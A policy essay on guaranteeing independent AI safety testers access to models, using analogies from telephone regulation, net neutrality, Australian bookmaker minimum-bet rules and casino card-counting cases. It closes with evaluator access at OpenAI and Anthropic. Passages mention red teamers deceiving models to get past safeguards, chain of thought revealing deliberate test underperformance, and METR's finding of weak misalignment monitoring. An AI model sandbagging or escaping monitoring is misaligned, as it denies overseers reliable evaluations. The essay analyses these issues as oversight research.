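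The statute would also need an exception for emergencies, when an AI company has to suspend someone immediately. Utilities can normally shut off a leaking gas line without discussing it with the customer first. In ordinary cases, the company would have to give the person notice and talk to them before suspending them.

### Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

AI companies object to what testers do with their models, whereas Memphis Light had no objection to what the Crafts did with their electricity. Two disputes about telephone accessories are a better precedent on this point.

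The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, dismissed the manufacturer's complaint in 1955. The D.C. Circuit sided with the manufacturer in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956), holding that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

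AT&T then rewrote its rules but still banned most devices, including the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. The Carterfone connected a telephone caller to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oil rig could talk to an office. The operator of a radio base station made the connection by placing her telephone handset in a cradle on the device. Carter sold about 3,500 of them. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used one, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

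AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the system. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC rejected this argument because nobody had shown that harmless devices interfered with that responsibility. AT&T's rule was too broad because it banned harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still ban devices that caused harm and set reasonable technical standards. The FCC also found the rule discriminatory because AT&T allowed its own connecting devices.

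OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" resembles AT&T's rule in both respects. It covers careful and reckless testing alike, and OpenAI lets invited testers do similar work. If AI companies were common carriers, OpenAI would probably have to replace it with a ban on harmful testing. OpenAI could reply that its invited testers have signed agreements and work under conditions it can check. That might justify requiring outsiders to meet comparable conditions, but it would not justify refusing those who agree to them.

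The comparison is weaker when it comes to proving that a use is harmless. An engineer could examine one Carterfone and learn what the other 3,499 would do to the network. But whether Marija's question about poisons is dangerous may depend on who asks it. A regulator could still approve a researcher's testing method, including how she stores and publishes her findings, but it would have to trust her to follow it.

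The slow pace of these changes is also a warning. The FCC sided with AT&T at first, and for years afterwards it answered inquiries by citing AT&T's ban without questioning whether the ban was valid. Almost twelve years passed between the Hush-A-Phone ruling and the Carterfone decision. Even then, according to a later FCC decision, AT&T's new rules required customers to get ordinary dialling equipment from the telephone company. Carter could keep selling the same device while he waited, but a model that Marija wants to test may be gone within a year.

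### Net neutrality

Net neutrality extends the same idea to companies that connect people to the internet. The FCC adopted its strictest rules in 2015, dropped them two years later and brought them back in 2024. The rules barred broadband companies from blocking lawful content, slowing traffic because of its content or the app that sent it, or speeding up some traffic in return for payment. Companies could still manage their networks for mainly technical reasons. For example, a company could slow its heaviest users during congestion, but it could not slow a video service because that service competed with its own.

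In 2008 the FCC acted against Comcast for secretly degrading file-sharing traffic. Comcast's conduct was similar to Anthropic's in 2026, when Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers. A court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency lacked the authority to issue it.

The 2024 rules also failed because the FCC lacked authority. The Sixth Circuit struck them down in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) on January 2, 2025, before they had taken effect. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can treat a company as a common carrier if it offers "telecommunications", which means sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. It cannot do so if the company offers only an "information service", such as a capability for generating, storing or transforming information. Courts had previously deferred to the FCC's classification of broadband, even as the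 FCC repeatedly changed it. But the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband was an information service. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced that the groups that had defended the rules would not appeal to the Supreme Court.

An AI model is a much clearer case than broadband. All it does is generate and transform information. When Marija asks a chatbot a question, it writes an answer rather than passing her words along unchanged. So the FCC almost certainly cannot make AI companies common carriers under the present law. Congress could pass a new law, and perhaps the states could too. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, and that the FCC probably cannot override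 them because it has no authority over net neutrality. The Sixth Circuit was interpreting a statute, so its ruling does not settle whether a new law would violate the companies' free-speech rights.

The rule against blocking would need the most rewriting for AI. It required a broadband company to deliver all lawful content, so the company could not block something even if it treated every customer the same. Marija's questions about poisons are lawful too. An equivalent rule for AI would require the model to answer them, along with identical questions from people who mean to use the answers to harm someone, and hardly anyone who worries about AI safety wants that. The exception for network management would not cover this filtering, because a company filters questions about poisons to prevent harm, not to keep its servers running. An AI law would need a separate exception for safety, and companies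 would rely on it whenever they banned a tester.

### The AI Neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan keep the rule against discrimination but leave out the rule against blocking. Their paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, includes a sample statute modeled on section 202 of the Communications Act. The statute would bar a company that offers an AI model from unreasonably discriminating among "similarly situated customers" in price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability or model versions. The company could still charge more for better service.

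The draft also bars companies from favoring businesses they have invested in when computing power is scarce, charging customers for switching to a rival model, or using an app's confidential information to compete with it. Companies would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and on quality. Publishing these would help testers a little, but a company could publish a general warning that it weakens some answers without saying which.

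The main case behind the proposal is Windsurf, which made a popular coding app. Windsurf let its users choose among several AI models, and Anthropic's Claude was an important one. In early May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off the company's direct access to some Claude models. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors.

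A spokesperson for Anthropic said it was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships" because its capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly at a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding product, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, another company bought the rest of the business, and Windsurf has since offered Claude again.

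Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented the cut-off. It probably would have if Windsurf was "similarly situated" to other coding apps, but they do not define the phrase. Anthropic could have argued that Windsurf was in a different situation because Anthropic's main rival was about to buy it. A court might disagree, since the proposal is meant to stop companies from punishing competitors, but the draft does not require it to.

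Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic complained that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. Of these disputes, this one comes closest to a ban on safety testing, but OpenAI was not an independent researcher, and Anthropic was presumably more worried about the coding comparisons than the safety ones.

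The proposal's security exception would cause testers more trouble than the undefined phrase. Under the sample statute, nothing requires a company to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this lets companies ignore abuse, but the drafters presumably meant that a company may refuse service to prevent such activity. On that reading, the word "deceptive" is a problem because people who test safeguards often lie to the model, for example by claiming to be doctors or saying that their question about poison is for a novel. When OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking, it complained of "deceptive prompts". A company could use the same word to ban almost any red teamer.

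The draft's definition of a foundation model is also very broad. It covers any AI component that uses statistical techniques to produce outputs from inputs, so a small company selling a spam filter would have the same duties as Google. The draft includes no right to notice or an appeal before a cut-off. It leaves enforcement for Congress to work out, suggesting federal agencies, state attorneys general or customer lawsuits. These gaps in procedure could easily matter more than the general rule to a tester with a deadline.

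Existing law does not go as far as a duty to serve. Brookings points out that US antitrust law may allow even a monopolist to refuse to deal with a competitor. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act restricts discrimination by large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

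### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The case for neutrality depends heavily on how much power the leading companies have. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what businesses spent on access to AI models in 2025. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that AI may even be a natural monopoly, which is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, a company's average cost per question falls as it grows. Its users may also provide data that helps it improve the model and attract more users.

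Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training has to be compared with the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, and answering users' questions roughly $5 billion. One company could then serve everyone for $6 billion. Two companies that split the market would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $7 billion, or 17% more. If a railway cost $5 billion to build and $1 billion to run, a second line would raise the total from $6 billion to $11 billion, an increase of 83%. A second AI company therefore adds far less cost than a second railway, and competition may easily be worth the extra cost.

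Competitors can also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. They also argue that companies now improve their models mainly by having them practice on hard problems with checkable answers, rather than on user data. People also prefer different models for different tasks, which leaves room for several companies.

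They conclude that the best policy for now may be to do nothing, and that utility-style control of prices and quality would be especially harmful while the technology is changing so fast. Ramzanali and Rajan anticipate part of this argument, suggesting that AI could be a "serial monopoly" in which each leader has great power for a few months, which can be long enough to ruin an app developer.

Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument on price and quality. Prices have fallen quickly and the leading developer has changed several times, both of which are unusual in a monopoly. But a rule against discrimination doesn't set prices, so their objection to utility regulation applies to it only weakly. Competition helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut it off, because its users still had other good models to choose from, but it can't help a tester in the same way. If Anthropic cuts Marija off, she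 can buy GPT-6 Astra the same afternoon, but testing it won't show whether Claude gives out poisoning recipes in Maltese.

### Which reasons apply to testers

Marija could therefore argue that every developer has a monopoly, because only Anthropic can sell her access to Claude. The same is true of most products, including a restaurant's own dishes, and restaurants have no general duty to serve critics. But a critic who is refused can send a friend, and a car magazine can buy a car from a dealer and take it apart. An AI company keeps the product on its own servers, knows who is using it, and can withdraw or change it in the middle of a test. So the monopoly argument works for testers only as an argument about this control, and it would apply equally to a company with 1% of the market.

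The oldest reason for the duty, that a business offers its services to everyone, fits AI companies better. OpenAI and Anthropic post their prices and sell to almost anyone with a credit card in a supported country. They could object that their terms exclude people who want to test the safeguards, so they have never offered their services to those people. But AT&T's published terms excluded the Carterfone, and that did not make the exclusion lawful. If it had, any company could escape the duty by adding a line to its terms.

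A company could escape the duty more honestly by not selling to the public. Anthropic chooses its customers for Claude Mythos 5 individually, so a duty based on serving the public would cover Fable 5 but probably not Mythos 5. This is a drawback because the models that companies consider too dangerous to sell widely are often those that most need testing. A strict duty might even lead a company to keep more of its models private.

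Necessity, at least in its traditional form, is a weak argument for protecting testers' access. By the 1980s, Maryland forbade utilities to cut off heating on freezing days, because someone without heat may die. If Marija lost access, she would lose a study and perhaps a tool she uses at work. It would be more convincing to argue that other people, such as parents in Malta whose children use the chatbot, need her results. That is a good reason to protect testing, but it differs from the reason for keeping the Crafts' lights on, which was the Crafts' own need.

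The argument from public privilege applies poorly to AI companies, which do not need an exclusive franchise or the right to run wires down every street. The blogger vrypan suggested in July 2026 that they owe the public something because they trained their models on centuries of other people's knowledge. That argument would justify a claim by everyone whose writing the companies used, and it gives no particular reason to favor safety researchers.

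### Whom a tester resembles

Under a rule against discrimination, somebody has to decide which other customers Marija should be compared with. She could be compared with anyone else who spends $420 on the API, with other people who ask about poisons, only some of whom are toxicologists, or with other testers, the only customers who share her purpose. If she is compared with other testers, a company could ban them all without discriminating against her.

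The telephone law mostly avoided this difficulty because it compared services rather than people. Two calls of the same length over the same distance were alike, whatever the callers talked about. The sample statute instead compares "similarly situated customers," so a company could argue that testers are riskier than other customers, set off more filters, take up more staff time, or publish papers that damage its reputation. The first three points are sometimes true.

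A law meant for testers could settle the matter by barring a company from treating a customer as different because she tests its product in good faith or publishes what she finds. The company could still treat her differently for reasons that would apply to anyone, such as failing to pay.

| What the company does | Would the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Refuses Marija an account because of her last paper | Yes |
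| Secretly gives her a weaker model because she is a tester | Yes |
| Sends everyone's questions about poisons to a weaker model | No |
| Suspends everyone who sets off the filter 100 times | Probably not |
| Keeps a version without safeguards for a few partners | Probably not |

### When everyone gets the same refusal

For her main study, Marija needs the same treatment as other customers, even though she wants an answer that none of them can get. She is testing the public version, so each refusal is a result.

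Equal treatment doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the model could do without its filters, because the filters apply to everyone. He could argue that he should be treated like the partners who have Mythos 5, but the company would usually be right to treat him differently until it had vetted him too. He needs a right to apply for more access than the public has, which demands more of the company than equal treatment does.

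Equal treatment also doesn't protect Marija when the company suspends people by a fixed rule. Suppose it closes any account after 100 flagged requests, and its filter flags 0.1% of an ordinary customer's requests but 90% of hers. An ordinary customer could send about 100,000 requests before losing his account, but she would lose hers after about 111, with barely 1% of the 10,000 answers she needs. This would happen even though the company applied the same rule to both and didn't intend to punish research.

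To finish her study, Marija needs permission to set off the filter more often than other customers may. That is a preference, which section 202(a) forbids only if it is undue or unreasonable. Memphis Light similarly argued to the Supreme Court that serving people during a dispute would discriminate against customers who had paid, but the Court was not persuaded. A judge would probably accept a preference for researchers too if it was limited to what their tests required. But if a legislature copied the telephone rules without adding an explicit exception for testing, the company could still suspend her after 111 questions.

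## Laws that make bookmakers and casinos accept skilled customers

Bookmakers dislike customers who are good at betting because they lose money to them, whereas telephone companies and electric utilities seldom mind another paying customer. Several Australian states make bookmakers take skilled customers' bets anyway, up to a fixed amount. An AI company may likewise dislike a tester because her findings can embarrass it or reduce its sales.

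### Why bookmakers restrict winners

A bookmaker that offers a horse at $5 pays $5, including the stake, for every dollar bet on the horse if it wins. If the horse has an 18% chance of winning, the bookmaker pays out 90 cents per dollar on average and keeps 10. A skilled customer looks for horses that the bookmaker has underrated. If he finds one at $5 with a 25% chance, the bookmaker pays out $1.25 on average for each dollar he bets.

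Bookmakers can often spot such people before they have won much. They compare the odds a customer got with the odds when betting closed, by which time the market has usually corrected its mistakes. Someone who regularly gets better odds than the closing ones is probably skilled, even if he has been unlucky so far. The bookmaker can then lower his "stake factor", the share of the normal maximum bet that it allows him.

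The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes an analysis of how bookmakers in the state limit customers' bets. Bookmakers tended to lower the limits of customers who consistently beat the final odds and raise the limits of those who did not. They had limited only 0.64% of accounts, but about 70% of those could bet less than a quarter of the normal maximum. Most customers' limits stayed the same over the next six months even if their betting got much better or worse, so a customer whom a bookmaker has misjudged may wait a long time for it to correct the limit.

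British bookmakers restricted 643,779 accounts in 2024, or 4.31% of those surveyed, according to *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a summary of official data by the law firm Wiggin. Just under half of the restricted accounts (about 47%) had made a profit, compared with 25% of all accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers restricted roughly 8% of the winning accounts and 3% of the others, so most winners were unrestricted, at least for the time being.

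Surveys of keen bettors give a much higher figure. In Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% of almost 10,000 respondents reported a restriction on at least one account in the past year. The two figures are compatible because the lower one counts accounts and the higher one counts people, who may have several accounts each. People who answer a long survey about betting are also unlikely to be typical customers.

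The British regulator got its data by asking the largest bookmakers for records of individual accounts. A regulator could ask AI companies for records of suspended accounts in the same way.

A skilled bettor and a safety tester both look for a company's mistakes while using the product it offers to everyone. A bookmaker could learn which of its odds are wrong from a skilled bettor's bets, and a developer could learn where its filters fail from Marija's study, but either company may find it easier to get rid of the customer.

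### The Northern Territory's failed rule

To stop online bookmakers from limiting customers' bets, regulators in Australia's Northern Territory required them to accept bets on horse, trotting and greyhound races up to a set limit on the bookmaker's potential loss. The regulators did not expect some bookmakers to respond in an obvious way, by closing the accounts of customers who repeatedly benefited from the rule.

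The rule was dropped in June 2013. The Northern Territory Racing Commission's *Minimum Bet Rule* (2013) attributes this largely to the "alarming rise in account closures" and to bookmakers' complaints that the rule was unworkable, so much of the evidence against the rule came from the bookmakers' own actions.

The commission also had a better reason, which was that an online bookmaker may receive hundreds of bets at once, while a bookmaker standing at a racecourse takes one bet at a time and can change the odds before accepting the next. If 500 customers each bet $250 on the same horse at odds of $5 before the online bookmaker can change them, it stands to lose $500,000. Disappointed customers could still bet at the racecourse or through a totalisator, a pool in which bettors share the stakes, the commission added, whereas Marija has no such alternative.

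### How the New South Wales rule works

New South Wales introduced its own rule on September 1, 2014, and this one also forbids bookmakers to close accounts to avoid it. Racing NSW, which runs thoroughbred racing in the state, made the rule a condition of using its race information. Bookmakers anywhere in Australia need that information to take bets on a race in Sydney, so those licensed in the Northern Territory have to comply too. Some online bookmakers would not fully support the rule, and that December the NSW Government (2014) announced a regulation to enforce it.

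The name "minimum bet limit" is confusing, because the rule does not force anyone to bet a minimum amount. It sets a floor under the maximum bet that a bookmaker may impose on a customer, in four steps:

1. The bookmaker displays its odds, say $5.
2. From 9 a.m. on race day, or 2 p.m. for a night meeting, a customer can demand a bet at those odds.
3. The bookmaker has to accept the bet up to the point where the customer stands to win the limit.
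4. The bookmaker may then change its odds, but it has to offer everyone the new ones. It owes each customer this amount only once per horse.

The limit applies to winnings, so the stake depends on the odds. The Gaming and Wagering Commission's *Minimum bet limits*, a guide to Western Australia's version, gives the example of a $1,000 limit at odds of $5:

stake = limit ÷ (odds − 1) = $1,000 ÷ 4 = $250.

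If the horse wins, the customer collects $1,250, including his $250 stake. Under the same limit, the bookmaker only has to accept $50 at odds of $21, but has to accept $2,000 at odds of $1.50. In each case, the bookmaker could lose $1,000 to that customer on the horse.

The table gives the limits for win bets in Australian dollars. "Large" means an annual turnover of at least $5 million on the relevant races in New South Wales, or at least $3 million in Western Australia.

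| Race | Large bookmaker | Small bookmaker |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales thoroughbreds, metropolitan | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| New South Wales thoroughbreds, elsewhere | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Victoria thoroughbreds, metropolitan | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Victoria thoroughbreds, elsewhere | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Western Australia thoroughbreds, main Perth club | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Western Australia thoroughbreds, most others | $1,000 | $500 |
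| Western Australia greyhounds | $500 or $750 | $300 |

The New South Wales figures come from Racing NSW's *Minimum Bet Limits* (2022) and are the same as in 2014, so inflation has reduced their real value. Racing Victoria adopted its rule, largely copied from New South Wales, in October 2016 after hearing from 480 bettors, bookmakers and others. Greyhound and harness racing in New South Wales have their own versions.

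### Avoidance, refusals and complaints

Racing NSW's *NSW Thoroughbred Race Field Information Use Approvals* (2026), the conditions in force since July, forbid a bookmaker to avoid the rule by closing an account, refusing to open one, restricting one, or giving a customer worse odds than those it displays. Nor may it move the customer to another of its brands that offers different odds, which resembles a developer quietly sending a tester to a weaker model. The conditions also ban "any other act" meant to avoid the rule.

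A bookmaker may still refuse a customer who has no money in his account, has committed fraud, or is secretly betting for someone else. It may also refuse him if laws on money laundering or problem gambling require it to. Racing NSW's *Race Field Standard Conditions 5.7 (d) (9)* (2017) also allows refusal for unauthorised scraping of the bookmaker's website and for multiple identical bets from connected people or a single internet address. A bookmaker that reasonably suspects someone of using a robot can make him bet by telephone.

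The conditions also let a bookmaker turn away a customer who has broken an important term of service, unless the term's main purpose is to avoid the rule or Racing NSW considers it unreasonable. An AI law would need a similar provision. Otherwise OpenAI could use its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" to refuse Marija the access the law was meant to guarantee.

Racing NSW's *Minimum Bet Limits Frequently Asked Questions* tells customers to ask the bookmaker for its reasons first and to complain within 14 days if they are still unhappy. Once Racing NSW notifies the bookmaker of a complaint, the bookmaker has seven days to hand over the relevant documents. During the dispute, it may not suspend or close the account unless money-laundering law requires it to. AI companies, by contrast, normally suspend people first and consider appeals later.

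Racing NSW can refer a bookmaker to the state government for prosecution, or cancel its approval, which would stop it from taking bets on the state's thoroughbred races. Racing NSW can do less for the person who complained, because it cannot order a bookmaker without a New South Wales licence to pay out on a bet that the bookmaker should have accepted. Marija would have a similar problem if she won her case after the developer had retired the model.

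### Evidence on whether the rule works

After nine months, Racing NSW's chief executive reported in *Minimum Bet Limits* (2015) that there had been "for the most part compliance". He gave no figures, and he was judging his own organization's rule. The same announcement tightened the requirement that bookmakers offer all customers the same odds, which suggests that some had been giving successful customers worse odds.

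The announcement does not cover the rule's effect on odds, but in theory the rule should make them slightly worse, because a bookmaker that cannot turn away skilled customers has to protect itself through the odds it offers everyone. If it cuts the horse with an 18% chance from $5 to $4.80, an ordinary customer's average loss rises from 10 cents per dollar to 13.6 cents. An AI company that had to keep its testers might likewise raise its prices or make its filters stricter for everyone. Stricter filters would not necessarily be bad, but they would inconvenience many people who were not testing anything.

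The best evidence that the rule is workable is that bookmakers have operated under the New South Wales version for twelve years and Victoria has copied it, although bookmakers got rid of the Northern Territory's version. This suggests that the rule has not ruined bookmakers, but it does not prove that bettors are better off.

### Card counters in New Jersey

Casinos have a similar problem with blackjack players who count cards. A card counter tracks the cards already dealt and bets more when the remaining ones favor the players. Kenneth Uston was a skilled card counter who wrote books about it.

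In January 1979, New Jersey's casino regulator restricted reshuffling, which greatly improved card counters' odds. On January 30, the Resorts International casino asked the regulator whether it could remove card counters. Later that day, after the regulator's chairman replied that no law forbade it, the casino barred Uston from its blackjack tables.

In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel, Inc.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled 5–0 that a casino could not exclude Uston, a card counter, for playing well. The court held that only the regulator could decide how people may play casino games, and Uston had followed the regulator's rules. It did not decide whether the regulator could ban card counters, and it let the casino keep Uston out for another 90 days while the regulator considered the question.

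This reasoning would not help Marija much. New Jersey's blackjack rules covered even the dealer's tone of voice, but no regulator writes the rules for prompting a chatbot. The court also said more broadly that businesses open to the public may not exclude people unreasonably, and noted that Uston had neither threatened anyone's safety nor disrupted the casino. This broader principle would help Marija more, though a developer would reply that questions about poisons do threaten people's safety. The court acknowledged that most American states let owners exclude almost anyone.

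Uston's victory was also less complete than it looked. The regulator held hearings and then let casinos use other methods against card counters. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Doug Grant, Inc. v. Greate Bay Casino Corporation* (2000) describes them:

| What the casino may do | Effect on the card counter |
|---|---|
| Reshuffle after any round | He loses track just as the cards turn in his favor |
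| Use more decks | He has more cards to follow |
| Shuffle continuously by machine | Counting becomes nearly useless |
| Lower the maximum bet for him alone | He cannot bet heavily when he has the advantage |
| Let him play only one hand at a time | He wins less, while his neighbors may play several |

The casino has to let a skilled customer play but can make sure that he seldom wins. Similarly, a law that only stopped AI companies from closing researchers' accounts would still let them throttle those accounts. The Northern Territory made the opposite mistake when it banned bookmakers from limiting customers' bets but let them close the accounts.

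Some of these methods also affect other people. When a dealer reshuffles to stop a card counter, everyone at the table gets the new cards, and the casino loses playing time. Players complained that casinos wrongly identified people as card counters and shared their pictures through detective agencies. Sixty players, most of them card counters, sued over the countermeasures and asked for at least $347 million. The Third Circuit rejected their racketeering claims because the regulator had approved the methods.

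The players had also complained of secrecy, but the judges replied that the casinos acted "quite openly", since anyone at the table can see the dealer shuffle. Marija could not see a developer switch her to a weaker model, so she would have to rely on the developer to tell her.

### Where businesses may exclude winners

Thomas Donovan, a card counter, lost a similar case in the Indiana Supreme Court. In *Donovan v. Grand Victoria Casino & Resort, L.P.* (2010), the court held that a business owner may exclude any customer, subject only to civil rights laws. A riverboat casino could therefore bar someone for playing too well.

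Britain treats bookmakers similarly. Its regulator says gambling has no "universal service obligation", and discrimination law does not protect people for being good at betting. But the regulator does want bookmakers to explain how, when and why they may restrict an account. Wiggin, whose article takes the bookmakers' side, expects them to resist giving reasons.

Massachusetts still lets bookmakers limit winners, but since June 1, 2026, they have had to notify each customer they limit within 48 hours and explain why. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes a DraftKings notice that cited activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", meaning the customer had bet when the odds were wrong. InGame found the same mistake, "indicative of indicative of", in several DraftKings letters and concluded that the company was using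 a template.

Bookmakers may also be able to avoid the Massachusetts rule by closing accounts. According to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, several bettors said bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending notices, and the regulator replied that the rule was not written with closures in mind. The complaints are unconfirmed, but they resemble what happened in the Northern Territory.

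Dorson (2025) reports in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* that a consultant told the state's regulator more competition would be the best solution. Betting exchanges, for example, match customers with each other, so they have less reason to care who wins. The advice is sensible for bettors, who can win money anywhere, but it would not help Marija.

### A guaranteed minimum for testers

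A law modelled on the New South Wales rule could guarantee each tester a minimum amount of access and leave the company free to decide whether to allow more. This would be a compromise between letting companies choose their testers and forcing them to tolerate unlimited testing.

| Betting rule | Possible rule for AI models |
|---|---|
| Accept bets at the displayed odds | Sell the public model at the posted price |
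| Up to $1,000 or $2,000 in winnings | Up to, say, 10,000 flagged requests |
| Once per horse for each customer | Once per model version for each tester |
| Do not close, restrict or divert accounts to avoid the rule | Do not ban testers, slow them down or send them to a weaker model to avoid the rule |
| Lower limits for small bookmakers | Lower limits for small developers |
| Ignore terms whose main purpose is avoidance | Ignore terms that forbid good-faith testing |

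The allowance should count only flagged requests, because those are what testers get suspended for. If the filter flags 90% of Marija's 10,000 questions, she uses 9,000 of her allowance and finishes the study. She would have a right to keep asking, but the company would not have to answer the questions its filter normally blocks.

A legislature writing an access law for AI researchers should not copy all of the exceptions in the betting laws. Marija uses a program to ask every question ten times from one address, so she would resemble the bettors who can be refused for using robots or placing identical bets. Bookmakers need these exceptions because repetition can multiply their losses, but a law that let AI companies refuse testers for repeating questions would exclude most careful studies.

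The number of requests would also need regular revision. Racing NSW could leave its limits unchanged for eight years with little harm, but 10,000 requests might be far too few for a model that fails once in a million tries. A regulator could instead base the allowance on the rarest failure it wants outsiders to be able to find. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries would require an allowance of about 30,000.

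This rule would be easier on the company than the betting rule in one respect. A bookmaker has to accept bets on which it expects to lose money, whereas Marija pays the price the developer sets. Her paper could cost the company much more than $2,000 in lost sales, and a limit on requests would not cap that loss. But if customers don't buy because they have learned something true about the product, the law has little reason to protect those sales.

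### Harm to other people

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that a winning bet mainly costs the bookmaker money, while an AI model's answer about poisons could kill someone who has no connection with the company. Betting can also harm outsiders, for example through money laundering, and the New South Wales rule lets bookmakers refuse customers on those grounds. But those refusals are exceptions to a rule about ordinary commercial losses, whereas possible harm to others is often an AI company's main reason to close an account.

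Suppose a would-be poisoner has a trick that gets a usable recipe from an AI model once in 10,000 tries. If the company closes his account after 111 tries, he has about a 1% chance of success. If the law guarantees him 10,000 tries, his chance is 63%. He might open more accounts anyway, but there is no reason for the law to make it easier for him.

An AI law therefore could not give everybody the same allowance, whereas the betting rule nearly does. Racing NSW does not need to know why a customer wants to back a horse, but an AI regulator would have to decide who counts as a good-faith tester, which is much harder than the arithmetic in the betting rule. The ban on suspending accounts during a dispute would also need an exception for emergencies, like the one for utilities.

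The allowance could depend on the subject. Anyone could get a generous allowance, without registering, for testing whether a chatbot treats women worse than men, because a bad answer to one tester does little harm. Testers asking about poisons, such as Marija, would have to register first, and there might be no guaranteed minimum for nerve agents.

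## Access by agreement with the developer

A guaranteed allowance of flagged requests would give Marija access only to the public version of a model. Invited evaluators already see much more, though generally no law entitles them to it. They sign a contract with the developer, and the developer decides whom to invite, what they may look at, how long they may stay and, to some extent, what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. By early December, one of the evaluators, Apollo Research, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had given it too little to look at.

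### The usual bargain

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access evaluators received and what they gave up for it. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organizations early versions of the model. Those studying biological and cyber risks could test it with and without its safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which sometimes shows that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

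In return, evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI said it checked their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But under the contract excerpts it published, everything an unreleased model produced was also confidential, as were the terms of the contract itself. An evaluator who thought the conditions were too strict might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, whatever they found, and some declined the money.

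METR persuaded several companies to go further for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the secrets that could appear in the public one. The exercise was not tied to a product release, so it could cover models that customers might never see.

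### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

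Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only of kinds of sensitive information that it has defined in advance. Anthropic also decides whether a given passage fits those definitions, so METR has to trust it not to read them too broadly.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

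Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support might make the evaluators more like bank examiners.

METR published a critical review five days after the announcement, but had written it under an older agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made changes after hearing from Anthropic, but these did not affect the conclusions.

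The section that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed claimed there was a low risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They guessed that this had been true in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

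The internal report also included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who carefully read everything Anthropic published could therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Outsiders also can't check METR's judgment, because they can't read the examples.

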